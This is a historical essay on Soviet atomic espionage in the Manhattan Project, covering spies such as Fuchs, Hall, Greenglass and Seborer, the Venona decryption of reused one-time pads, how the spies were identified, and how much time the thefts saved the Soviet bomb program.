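Gold told the FBI in 1950 that Fuchs had given him information twice in New York, once in Cambridge, and twice in Santa Fe, in June and September 1945. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the start of Fuchs's wartime disclosures from Los Alamos to June 1945, which overlooks the Cambridge meeting. A Soviet cable of April 1945 discusses material from Fuchs, including data on the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. In June, Fuchs described the implosion bomb that the laboratory was about to test.

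Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was one of the youngest physicists on the project. He was a junior member of the scientific staff, but his work on implosion experiments gave him direct knowledge of the plutonium bomb.

Hall, like Fuchs, volunteered. In October 1944, aged nineteen and on leave in New York, he offered his services to a Soviet representative. According to Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive, he said that only the Soviet Union "could be trusted with such a terrible thing," and that since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, the Soviet Union ought to keep up with its development. In old age he put more weight on the danger of an American monopoly. The two explanations overlap, but the first relies more on trust in the Soviet Union than on a balance of power. It is also better evidence of his motives in 1944, though he was then speaking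 to people whose confidence he wanted.

Saville Sax, a Harvard friend of Hall's, carried Hall's first reports from New Mexico. Lona Cohen, an American who worked for the KGB with her husband Morris, replaced Sax in the summer of 1945. Hall gave the Soviets a description of the implosion bomb and, according to a cable of May 1945, information on methods of separating uranium.

In the early 1990s, KGB veterans wrote about another spy at Los Alamos, "Perseus," and some historians looked for him. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) conclude that Russian intelligence had invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly named.

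### Why Moscow wanted more than one source

Soviet officials knew how easily an intelligence service could plant false documents, because they did it themselves. Beria suspected a trick when the first British reports arrived. Stalin later told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, to check the stolen information himself, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*. A false design could have wasted years of work, and the scientists had reason to fear for their lives if a test failed.

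The Soviets could check Fuchs's reports against Hall's. Fuchs was a German-born theorist with the British team, and Hall was a young American experimenter. Neither knew the other was a spy, and they used different couriers. If the FBI had caught one of them and was feeding him false papers, his reports would probably have contradicted the other man's. When both described an implosion bomb, the Soviets had good reason to believe Los Alamos was building one.

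The two men's agreement did not prove that the bomb would work, because both drew on the thinking of the same laboratory and could have repeated the same mistake. The test in July 1945 showed that it did.

### Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg's network

David Greenglass, an Army machinist from New York, had much less access. He belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers assigned to the project. Carr describes him as a "semi-skilled" member of the division that prepared the explosives for the implosion bomb. He knew the shapes of some of the explosive charges and how they were cast, and he made models of parts for tests.

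Greenglass was a communist who came to the KGB through his family. His sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who had already recruited friends for Soviet intelligence, many of whom had known one another in the communist movement at the City College of New York. They included Joel Barr, Alfred Sarant, William Perl and Morton Sobell, and most of what they supplied concerned radar, aircraft and other military electronics. When Rosenberg learned that his brother-in-law worked at Los Alamos, he saw a chance to obtain information about the atomic bomb as well. Greenglass's wife Ruth took the proposal to him in New Mexico in November 1944, and he accepted. He gave Rosenberg his first notes and sketches while on leave in New York in January 1945.

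Greenglass had limited information to offer, according to a KGB report quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Anatoli Yatskov*. His workshop made detonator parts, and he handed over a cartridge for a detonator. His other information on the bomb came from "stories of friends" who worked at the site. The KGB also asked him to describe colleagues who might make good recruits. Greenglass could not have explained the bomb as Fuchs did, but he could confirm details and lead the KGB to someone with better access.

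### Gold's trip to New Mexico, June 1945

Fuchs and Gold had arranged in Cambridge to meet on a bridge in Santa Fe in June. Before Gold left, his superior, Anatoli Yatskov, told him to collect material from Greenglass in Albuquerque as well. Yatskov was a KGB officer at the Soviet consulate in New York who called himself Yakovlev, and Gold knew him as "John."

Gold later said he had objected because combining two assignments broke the rules of espionage. Yatskov answered that the matter was important, according to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*. He gave Gold half of a Jell-O box. Greenglass had the other half and could match the two to confirm who had sent Gold.

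Gold took the train through Chicago to Albuquerque and then a bus to Santa Fe. On the afternoon of Saturday, June 2, he met Fuchs, who had driven down from Los Alamos in his own car. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* identifies the meeting place as the Castillo Street Bridge. Fuchs told Gold about the coming test and gave him a packet of papers. The mail censors had no chance to see the packet because Fuchs had brought it out in his car.

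Gold returned to Albuquerque by bus that evening. Greenglass was out, and wartime travelers had filled the hotels, so Gold slept in the hallway of a rooming house, presumably with the secrets of the plutonium bomb with him. On Sunday morning he went back to the apartment where Ruth Greenglass lived and her husband spent his weekends. Gold and Greenglass matched their pieces of the box. Greenglass had not finished writing, so Gold came back in the afternoon to collect several pages of notes and sketches and the names of possible recruits. He gave Greenglass an envelope containing $500.

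Gold then took the train east and gave both sets of papers to Yatskov in New York. He had paid his own way. He told the FBI that he took roundabout routes because of wartime travel conditions, not to shake off a tail. The operation was long and clumsy, and an alert policeman might have stopped it at several points, but nobody was following Gold.

Intelligence services normally give each courier one source for the same reason that Groves wanted each worker to know one job. If the police catch the courier, he can betray only one person. Yatskov gave up that protection to save a second trip across the country. In August 1945 the New York station again scheduled Gold to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass in mid-September, as Spartacus Educational's *Harry Gold* recounts. Because Gold knew both men, his arrest five years later led the FBI from Fuchs to Greenglass and then to Julius Rosenberg.

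Gold did meet Fuchs that September. Distillations' *Harry Gold* (2019) describes Fuchs picking Gold up outside a church in Santa Fe and driving into the mountains, where they talked in the car above the lights of the city. Gold told Yatskov afterwards that security around the atomic sites had become much tougher since June and that local people were suspicious of strangers.

### What did Oscar Seborer hand over?

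Oscar Seborer, like Greenglass, was an Army technician. Almost nothing is known about which secrets he passed. He came from a New York family with many communist connections and had studied electrical engineering. The Army sent him first to Oak Ridge and then to Los Alamos, where he started work on December 21, 1944. His group developed the electrical circuit that fired the implosion bomb's detonators at the same moment. He also helped with measurements for the July 1945 test.

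Seborer's contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, and a friend of Seborer's eldest brother. In 1955 Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb," showed it to Jack Childs, a fellow communist who was also an FBI informant, and burned it.

A second line of evidence is a 1947 KGB message in Vassiliev's notes. It mentions "Godsend," a source who had been at Los Alamos and belonged to a group that included his two brothers. Klehr and Haynes match this group to the Seborers and its organizer to Needleman. The match establishes that Seborer was a source, and it is persuasive because the details came from two separate places and neither Needleman nor Childs could have seen the KGB's message.

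It is less clear how much information Seborer gave. The 1947 message also describes the group as barely used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he might have supplied the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945, but they have only circumstantial evidence. They add that the Soviet Union awarded him the Order of the Red Star in 1964, citing a blog post that a Moscow physicist wrote after Seborer died in 2015. A medal awarded almost twenty years after the war does not show what he did to earn it.

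In January 2020 a New York Times article claimed that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies. Carr rejects this, arguing that Seborer would have learned from his job about the firing circuit, measurement methods and perhaps some assembly work, but little about explosives, metallurgy or the physics of the weapon. Carr relies partly on official access rules, which a spy might have evaded. Open safes gave Seborer opportunities, and Greenglass had shown how much a technician could learn from friends. These points leave the question open, but the newspaper had no document showing that Seborer took anything from outside his own field. Needleman's mention of a "formula" is also weak evidence, because he was a lawyer and there is no formula for a bomb.

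### Secrets from the plants

Russell McNutt was closer to uranium separation than Fuchs and Hall, who reported on it from a distance. A civil engineer whom Julius Rosenberg recruited in New York, McNutt worked for Kellex on the design of K-25, the uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, and gave the KGB plans of it. The KGB hoped he would move to Oak Ridge, where he could have seen how the plant ran, but he turned the transfer down. That limited his value, because he could supply plans of the intended layout but did not work with the people who had to get the plant running.

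George Koval, a Soviet agent, got inside the Manhattan Project. He was born in Iowa, emigrated with his parents to the Soviet Union in the 1930s and studied chemistry in Moscow. The GRU trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The Army drafted him without discovering where he had spent those years, gave him technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge in 1944. He monitored radiation there, so he went from building to building while most workers stayed in one. In 1945 he did similar work at Dayton, Ohio, where the project purified polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction.

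Russian accounts credit Koval with reports on production at Oak Ridge and on polonium. Most of these accounts appeared after President Putin gave him a posthumous award in 2007, so they probably play up his achievements. There is little American evidence. When the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, in 1944, it found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from Koval, but Seborer was also working at Oak Ridge that year.

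McNutt and Koval could pass on layouts, methods and production figures, but not the skill of the people who kept the machinery running in Tennessee.

### What compartmentalization did and did not limit

Compartmentalization worked best against people with narrow jobs. Greenglass saw castings and models, and Seborer saw circuits, so neither could have given Moscow a full account of the bomb. At Oak Ridge, most workers did not know what their plant was making.

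Compartmentalization was much less effective against people whose work crossed its boundaries. A theorist who calculates how an implosion behaves has to understand the whole device, and a radiation monitor has to enter every building with radioactive material in it. The project could not deny Fuchs or Koval this access without giving up their work. Nor could it stop friends from talking after hours, as the KGB's report on Greenglass shows.

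Compartmentalization also became much less effective once the Soviets had spies in several compartments. An engineer at Kellex and a machinist at Los Alamos could not combine what they knew, but Kurchatov could compare their reports. He sometimes had a wider view of the American project than most of the Americans working on it.

Some scientists thought that compartmentalization also hindered the work. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and said that working under the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, told Congress that without it the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Nobody can test his figure, and he detested the Army's control. But James Franck, a physicist who accepted that the officers had to be strict, also thought that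 secrecy had wasted talent and time.

Two of the scientists who could attend Oppenheimer's colloquia, Fuchs and Hall, were spies. Closing the colloquia would probably have made little difference to Fuchs, who learned what he needed from his own calculations. Hall might have known less about the rest of the laboratory, but his own experiments would still have taught him about implosion.

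## How were the wartime spies found?

The Army caught none of the four Soviet sources at Los Alamos while they worked there. Investigators identified all four between 1949 and 1955, each time starting from a lead on the Soviet side: a telegram, a courier, or an associate who confided in an informant. The first lead came from telegrams that the Venona project deciphered.

### How Venona worked

Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent bulky documents home by diplomatic pouch and urgent messages by commercial telegram. Wartime censorship gave the U.S. government copies of all foreign cables (Hatch 2022, *VENONA*), and the enciphered ones went to the Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall, Virginia. Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, began sorting them on February 1, 1943. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner 1996), the colonel who ordered the work was not looking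 for atomic spies but was worried that Moscow might make a separate peace with Germany.

A Soviet code clerk encrypted each message in two steps. He first used a codebook to replace its words and phrases with four-digit numbers. He then added random digits, called the additive or key, from a pad, and the recipient had a matching copy. He added each pair of digits without carrying (addition modulo 10), so 8 plus 9 gave 7. The recipient subtracted the same digits and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook. If the key is random, secret and used only once, nobody can break such a message, even with a stolen codebook.

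The clerks generally used their pads correctly, but for a few months in early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic center made the mistake of printing more than 35,000 pages of key in duplicate and binding the copies into separate pads. The same page could therefore reach both a KGB officer in New York and a trade official reporting on American war supplies, and neither could have known.

Suppose that one clerk enciphers the code number 2504 and another enciphers 6182, and that both use the key 7391:

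| | First message | Second message | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code number | 2504 | 6182 | 6422 |
| Key | 7391 | 7391 | 0000 |
| Telegram as sent | 9895 | 3473 | 6422 |

All the subtraction is digit by digit, modulo 10. An analyst sees only the bottom row, but subtracting one telegram from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two code numbers.

The analyst still does not know either code number, but if he guesses that the first message contains a common phrase whose number is 2504, he can subtract 6422 and get 6182 for the second. If he has seen 6182 in similar places elsewhere, the guess is probably right. Subtracting 2504 from 9895 then gives him the key, 7391. A wrong guess usually produces numbers that do not match anything elsewhere. The actual key came in groups of five digits, but the arithmetic was the same.

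The analysts first had to find telegrams that shared a page of key. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first duplicates in the trade messages in autumn 1943. On May 1, 1944, KGB clerks began marking the starting point of the key in a new way, which unintentionally made duplicates easier to find. Benson and Warner suspect that Moscow made the change to satisfy worried superiors, perhaps after a White House aide told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. By November, Cecil Phillips and his colleagues had worked out the new marking, and they went on to find hundreds of KGB pages that matched pages in the trade messages.

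After removing the key, the codebreakers had a string of code numbers but no codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, worked out the meanings from how the numbers repeated and where they stood in a sentence. Late in 1946 he solved the table that Soviet clerks used to spell out English names letter by letter. On December 20 he read part of a two-year-old KGB message that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

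Arlington Hall had held a photocopy of a partly burned Soviet codebook since 1945, but it belonged to an earlier system, and nobody recognized its use until 1953, according to *Venona Story*, a history by the National Security Agency, which inherited the program. The analysts never read most of the traffic. They could read 49 percent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1944, 15 percent for 1943 and under 2 percent for 1942. Even the readable messages often had gaps.

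### From cover name to person

The telegrams rarely gave an agent's real name. The KGB used cover names for its agents and for people who had nothing to do with spying, such as President Roosevelt, who appears as KAPITAN. In the summer of 1947 Gardner reported on an unidentified Soviet source called LIBERAL, formerly ANTENNA. According to one message, LIBERAL had been married for about five years to a 29-year-old woman named Ethel. Even with her first name and age, the FBI did not identify LIBERAL as Julius Rosenberg until June 1950.

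The Army first told the FBI about the decrypts in late August or early September. NSA gives the year as 1947, but Benson and Warner give it as 1948. It must be 1947, because Benson and Warner also write that the FBI agent Robert Lamphere joined the liaison work in the spring of 1948. He worked on it full time from that October. Gardner gave him translations, and Lamphere returned names and facts from the FBI's files, which helped Gardner read more of the messages.

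Investigators mostly compared what telegrams revealed about an agent's job and movements with personnel and travel records. According to a January 1945 message, the agent SIMA was moving to a post at the Justice Department in Washington. Judith Coplon, a young analyst there, had transferred from New York at that time. According to another message, the agent ZVENO had just spent four weeks on an Italian course in Virginia and would leave for Britain by mid-July 1943. William Weisband, a Russian linguist in the Army's codebreaking service, had studied a language at Arlington Hall that June and sailed on July 17.

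Analysts could match a cover name to the wrong person. In one translation, they first identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, then corrected the name by hand to Walter Lippmann, a newspaper columnist. A single matching detail was weak evidence, but a person whose job, dates and journeys all fitted several messages was very likely the right one.

### Fuchs confesses

Several of the decrypted telegrams reported meetings between Harry Gold and a Manhattan Project scientist whom the KGB called REST and later CHARLES. Investigators narrowed the suspects to two German-born members of the British team, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. One message also quoted a scientific paper that Fuchs had written. Benson and Warner date the identification to September 1949, while NSA puts it in the summer. MI5 was already opening Fuchs's mail in July, so he must have been a serious suspect by then.

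In February 1950 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, said that Fuchs had not been under suspicion until late December 1949, according to the press report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. Fuchs had in fact come under suspicion at least five months earlier.

MI5 needed a confession from Fuchs because it could not show the decrypts to a court and had found no other evidence. It also could not simply force him out of Harwell. Coldspur's *Liverpool University* explains that officials feared driving suspected atomic scientists to flee to the Soviet Union with everything they knew.

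MI5 assigned William Skardon, a former police officer, to question Fuchs. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, and Fuchs had already told Harwell that this might be a security problem. Skardon used it as a pretext for a series of talks about Fuchs's personal life. In December 1949 he told Fuchs that MI5 knew he had spied, and Fuchs denied it. MI5 says Skardon won Fuchs's trust over several months, but PBS NOVA dates the start of the questioning to December and the confession to January 24, 1950, less than two months later.

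Skardon's report on the confession, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, suggests that he nearly failed to get it. When he urged Fuchs to clear his conscience, Fuchs replied, "I will never be persuaded by you to talk." Fuchs seemed preoccupied during lunch, then proposed that they hurry back to his house, where he said he would answer questions after all. He then admitted spying, and three days later, at the War Office in London, he dictated and signed a statement.

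Codebreaking led MI5 to question Fuchs, but his conviction depended on his willingness to confess. If he had kept denying everything, MI5 could probably have ended his career but not convicted him.

### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs was less willing to give away other people. In his statement he said he was not sure he could do anything that might expose the intermediaries between him and the Soviet government. He knew his American courier only as "Raymond." FBI agents questioned him in London from May 20 to June 2, 1950, according to an FBI file, but they already had other leads to the courier from the decrypts. On May 22 the Bureau arrested Harry Gold in Philadelphia after a search of his house turned up evidence against him.

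Lamphere had suspected since February that the agent called CALIBRE was an enlisted man who had served at Los Alamos. Gold had met such a man in Albuquerque in June 1945, and his information led the FBI to David Greenglass. Greenglass confessed on June 15, 1950, and implicated Julius Rosenberg, whom the FBI questioned the next day. By the end of the month the FBI had matched Rosenberg to the code name LIBERAL, and it arrested him in July. Two decrypted messages also implicated Ethel Rosenberg.

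Kim Philby, a KGB agent in British intelligence, learned by late September 1949 that the codebreakers believed CHARLES was Fuchs. In October, Moscow reportedly began warning agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to escape through Mexico. Lona Cohen, who had carried Hall's reports, disappeared with her husband in June 1950. Gold and Greenglass were still in the United States when the FBI arrested them.

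Theodore Hall was easier to identify, because a 1944 message about his recruitment gave his real name. Gardner translated it in 1949 or 1950, and the FBI soon matched Hall to the cover name MLAD ("Youngster") in other messages. Agents questioned him in 1951, but without a confession the government never charged him. The public learned about Hall only when the NSA released the decrypts in 1995.

### Why the decrypts stayed out of court

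The Army shared the decrypts with the FBI on condition that nobody reveal their existence or use them as evidence. Hatch describes them as "starter kits" for investigators, who then had to find separate evidence for a trial. The restriction complicated the case against Coplon. The FBI sent documents through her office as bait and arrested her in March 1949, with papers in her purse, while she was meeting a Soviet official. At her trial Lamphere could say only that suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Appeals courts overturned both of her convictions.

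The Army kept the secret less well than it had hoped. Weisband had worked in the Russian section at Arlington Hall since 1945, and Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. Philby received translations regularly from 1949. So the jury at the Rosenberg trial in 1951 did not know that the Americans were reading Moscow's old telegrams, although Moscow had known for years. Secrecy still had some value, because the Soviets probably could not tell how many messages Arlington Hall had read. But Benson and Warner think it also polarized the argument over Soviet espionage, as critics who sensed that the government was holding something back wondered whether people like Rosenberg were scapegoats.

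Even if secrecy had not been a concern, the decrypts would have made difficult evidence. In a February 1956 memorandum, Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, considered using them in court. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* calls the memorandum the only known government analysis of how reliable they were. Belmont compared them to the teletypes that FBI field offices sent to headquarters. A decrypted telegram was one Soviet officer's summary of what an agent had told him, and that officer would not have come from Moscow to testify. The text had gaps, and the FBI had usually deduced the defendant's identity. A defense lawyer could have attacked all of this and asked the codebreakers to explain their methods in open court.

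### Defectors, informants and archives

Igor Gouzenko's defection exposed spies much faster. He was a GRU code clerk, and the messages he took from the embassy on September 5, 1945, identified current agents. One of them, Alan Nunn May, confessed within six months. Gouzenko brought no codebooks or pads, and he helped the Venona analysts only by explaining Soviet procedures.

In 1942 Whittaker Chambers, a former GRU agent, told the FBI about his work for the Soviets, but the FBI did not question him in detail until May 1945. In August 1943 it received an anonymous letter, typed in Russian, that named Soviet intelligence officers in North America. The bureau judged the letter largely accurate and watched the people named, but apparently did not show the letter to other agencies until after the war.

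The FBI found Oscar Seborer through two informants inside the American Communist Party, the brothers Jack and Morris Childs. In November 1954 Jack Childs went to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who had been Seborer's contact, and heard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer." According to Klehr and Haynes, Childs got the rest from Needleman over the following year. Needleman wanted news of two brothers who had gone to the Soviet bloc. When Childs demanded to know why he should pass on the request, Needleman told him that Oscar had been "in New Mexico," and later that he had given the Soviets atomic secrets. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed the New Mexico conversation.

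Seborer had left the United States in July 1951. The FBI could not investigate him openly because questions about him would have reached Needleman and exposed Childs. It finally approached a relative who had written to the State Department in 1952 about the missing family, and used her worry as a cover for its interviews. The case stayed in the FBI's files until 2011, when the Bureau released a few dozen relevant pages among tens of thousands. Klehr and Haynes published the story in 2019.

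Melita Norwood might never have been discovered without Vasili Mitrokhin's notes from the KGB's files, which reached the British after the Soviet Union collapsed. She had stopped spying twenty years earlier. A court might not have accepted his copies as evidence, but they gave MI5 her name.

Other Soviet records exposed or confirmed several more spies once they were opened. Alexander Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive, public since 2009, contain the proof against Engelbert Broda. They also include the 1947 message about Seborer, codenamed "Godsend," that Arlington Hall had never deciphered. George Koval became publicly known in 2007, when Russia gave him an award.

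### How long it took

The table gives the year each of eight atomic sources first passed secrets (as far as anyone knows), the year Western investigators first identified the source as a spy, and the year the public found out.

| Spy | Main route | First disclosure | First identified | Public exposure | Years to identification | Years to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Gouzenko | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | 0 | 1 |
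| David Greenglass | Gold, Venona | 1945 | 1950 | 1950 | 5 | 5 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Venona, confession | 1941 | 1949 | 1950 | 8 | 9 |
| Theodore Hall | Venona | 1944 | 1949–50 | 1995 | 5–6 | 51 |
| Melita Norwood | Mitrokhin | 1937 | 1992 | 1999 | 55 | 62 |
| George Koval | Russian award | 1944 | Uncertain | 2007 | Uncertain | 63 |
| Engelbert Broda | MI5 inquiry, KGB files | 1942 | 1953 | 2009 | 11 | 67 |
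| Oscar Seborer | FBI informant, KGB files | about 1945 | 1955 | 2019 | 10 | 74 |

Some of the dates are approximate. The date for Norwood is the year she began spying, though she passed atomic material only later. MI5 had suspected Broda well before 1953, when its officers wrote that they felt sure. Even so, the dates show that investigators usually needed between five and eleven years, and that five of the eight names took more than half a century to become public. Only Nunn May was identified early enough to be stopped while his access to the wartime project was still recent.

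### The spies who left no trace

No background check or laboratory security office provided the decisive lead in any of these cases, though checks did raise doubts about some of the spies. In August 1949 the commander of a Navy laboratory in Connecticut recommended removing Seborer as a security risk because of his communist associations, but a review board overruled him three weeks later. Nobody involved suspected that Seborer had spied at Los Alamos. Evidence of his spying existed only in Soviet files and in the memories of people who had worked with the Soviets.

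The list of known spies is a biased sample, because an agent could get onto it only if a telegram, file, courier or colleague exposed him and the evidence reached the West. A spy who dealt with a single careful officer, and whose file is still closed in Moscow, would not appear on it.

GRU agents are probably underrepresented among the known spies. Hatch estimates that analysts solved about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages, but only about 500 of 7,000 from the GRU. Vassiliev and Mitrokhin worked from KGB files, so they did little to correct the imbalance. The KGB traffic has gaps too. Its San Francisco messages contain almost nothing about the atomic bomb, although other sources confirm that the Soviets were spying on atomic research from there in 1942 and 1943. NSA could not read the San Francisco messages from 1942, or any from Los Angeles.

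The dates are also skewed toward the war. Soviet clerks used most of the duplicate pages between 1942 and 1944, so Venona was best at finding people who were active then. A fall in the number of known spies after 1945 may be partly due to the KGB printing its pads correctly again. The average delay is also too short, because it leaves out spies whom investigators still haven't found. American counterintelligence again depended on the other side's papers in 1995, when a walk-in supplied a Chinese document that described American warheads.

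## How much time did spying save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of the American implosion bomb, which Fuchs and Hall had described to Soviet intelligence. Estimates of how much time spying saved range from none to about three years. They differ so widely because the Soviets could not use the stolen design until they had plutonium for a bomb.

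### From the spies to the laboratory

Soviet leaders made little use of the first reports. The British MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, while the German army was advancing on the city, and nobody acted on it, partly because Beria suspected a trick. *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (Zhang, 2023), a study based on published Soviet documents, instead attributes the inaction to Beria's fear that pursuing the matter would cause trouble with Britain. He may have had both worries.

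The intelligence services also kept the reports to themselves. In May 1942 the GRU began asking the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could make a weapon from a uranium chain reaction. The Academy answered that it had no information on foreign research, which the services had in their own files, and that it thought a weapon unlikely during the war. Beria had a summary ready for Stalin in March 1942 but did not send it until October 6. By then Stalin had already ordered uranium research to resume, on September 28, partly because of a notebook captured from a German officer.

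Kurchatov first reviewed the intelligence on November 27, 1942, and concluded that Soviet uranium research was behind British and American work in every respect. He then reviewed new material regularly and told the intelligence services what to look for next. In a letter quoted in Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he told Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising the project, that the reports allowed his scientists "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

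Zhang writes that before the war, Soviet physicists had settled on a reactor that used enriched uranium and ordinary water, although they could not enrich uranium in quantity. In 1943 they learned from intelligence that the Americans had run a reactor with natural uranium and graphite, and Kurchatov made reactors using graphite or heavy water the priority. They also learned from intelligence that uranium-238, which they had considered useless for a bomb, could be turned into plutonium. In the summer of 1944 the GRU delivered drawings, calculations and test records from the first Chicago reactor, along with information on making graphite and uranium metal.

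Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists that some of the results he gave them came from spying. He presented stolen results as promising lines of research, or as his own ideas in seminars, and left his colleagues to work them out independently. *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) explains that Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition, and that many scientists assumed another secret group had been working on the same problems. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, was one of the few who saw some of the intelligence.

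This way of working duplicated effort, but it also exposed mistakes. In 1943 Kurchatov made his own calculations to check the spies' reports about plutonium. By early 1944 Soviet calculations of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need agreed with the intelligence. Soviet laboratories also tested the reports on reactors and on electromagnetic separation of uranium.

Beria did not trust the scientists either. When one of them showed him plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. After the 1949 test he asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two explosions had looked alike.

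Spies gave the Soviet Union several years' warning, but its leaders wasted much of it. Despite the intelligence it had received, the Soviet project was still small when the war ended. Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved, including miners and construction workers.

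### Copying the American bomb

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy. The accounts are compatible, since much of the pressure came from Beria, but "exact" is probably too strong. Holloway points out that reproducing every detail would have been more expensive than following the design.

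Copying was also the safest choice, because the American design had already worked twice, but Kurchatov had an alternative. When intelligence on newer American bombs arrived in 1948, he rated it highly but thought a design he was proposing was more efficient.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design on September 24, 1951. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts its yield at 38 kilotons of TNT, compared with 22 kilotons for the copy of the American bomb tested in 1949. The designers were evidently capable of improving on the American bomb when they copied it. But the 1951 test does not prove that they would have had their own bomb by that year without spying, because they had already built and tested an American one and had read about its successors. On the other hand, they would have started on their own design sooner if they had not been busy with the copy.

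### What the estimates rest on

In his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway wrote that the best estimates put a Soviet bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, 16 to 40 months after the actual test. He based this mainly on the strength of Soviet science and engineering. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had been studying explosive chain reactions since 1939, and in 1941 they calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, in a paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion. Scientists this capable could make good use of stolen material, but they could also have built a bomb without it. Holloway's dates are an informed judgment, since nobody can reconstruct how long the project would have taken without espionage.

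Popular accounts commonly say that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, often without explaining how they arrived at the figure. Some Russian writers estimate a year at most. When retired intelligence officers began claiming much of the credit for the bomb in the early 1990s, Khariton and Smirnov denied in *The Khariton version* that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. *Soviet scientists speak out* reports a lecture in which the two men pointed to the work of Soviet nuclear physicists before 1941.

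Both sides had a stake in the answer. Holloway observes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the quarrel was partly about whether Russia could do original science or had to keep borrowing from the West. Khariton knew more than most because he had seen intelligence reports, but he was also defending his life's work. Many of his colleagues sincerely remembered solving problems themselves and could not have known that Kurchatov had steered them toward the answers. Their memories, though good evidence of how hard they worked, are therefore poor evidence of how much the spies contributed.

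Michael Gordin takes the most skeptical view in his 2009 book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. He argues that Soviet scientists checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that it may not have saved them any time, although it certainly spared them a great deal of uncertainty. His claim about time is less convincing than his claim about uncertainty, because checking a result is usually easier than discovering it, and a team that has finished checking a sound design can build it. Even where intelligence did not save work, it could remove uncertainty. Kurchatov, for example, could commit scarce uranium to a graphite reactor knowing that such a reactor had already run in Chicago.

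### When a stolen design saves nothing

A plutonium bomb needs both a workable design and enough plutonium, so the earliest possible test date is the later of the two dates on which these are ready:

*test date = the later of "design ready" and "plutonium ready"*

The table uses invented dates to show what follows from this. In this example, theft brings the design forward by two years and has no effect on the plutonium date. The table then moves either the plutonium date or both design dates two years earlier and two years later.

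| Illustration | Plutonium ready | Stolen design ready | Own design ready | Test with theft | Test without theft | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1949 | 1949 | 1951 | 1949 | 1951 | 2 |
| Plutonium two years later | 1951 | 1949 | 1951 | 1951 | 1951 | 0 |
| Plutonium two years earlier | 1947 | 1949 | 1951 | 1949 | 1951 | 2 |
| Both designs two years earlier | 1949 | 1947 | 1949 | 1949 | 1949 | 0 |
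| Both designs two years later | 1949 | 1951 | 1953 | 1951 | 1953 | 2 |

The theft saves no time if the country would have finished its own design by the time it had the plutonium. In the starting case, the theft would save one year if the plutonium arrived in 1950. The same logic weakens Gordin's argument about checking, because checking a design does not delay the test if scientists do it while they wait for plutonium.

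Plutonium was late in the actual Soviet project. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet that date. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. According to Gordin, Groves had arranged for the Western allies to control 97 percent of the world's known supply. Soviet geologists had done little prospecting, and the authorities did not recognize the size of the deposits in the Ore Mountains of occupied Germany until 1946.

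On a Soviet mission to Germany in 1945, the physicists Khariton and Isaak Kikoin found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. Kurchatov told Khariton that this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. The find may therefore have saved as much time on that reactor as some writers think all the spies saved on the bomb.

The first production reactor began working on June 19, 1948, and *Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the first plutonium metal to mid-1949, only weeks before the test. Holloway told his interviewer that problems had shut this reactor for a year. The shutdown must have been much shorter, because the reactor had to produce the bomb's plutonium in the fourteen months between its start and the test. Still, any long interruption at this stage would have delayed the test, however good the bomb's design was.

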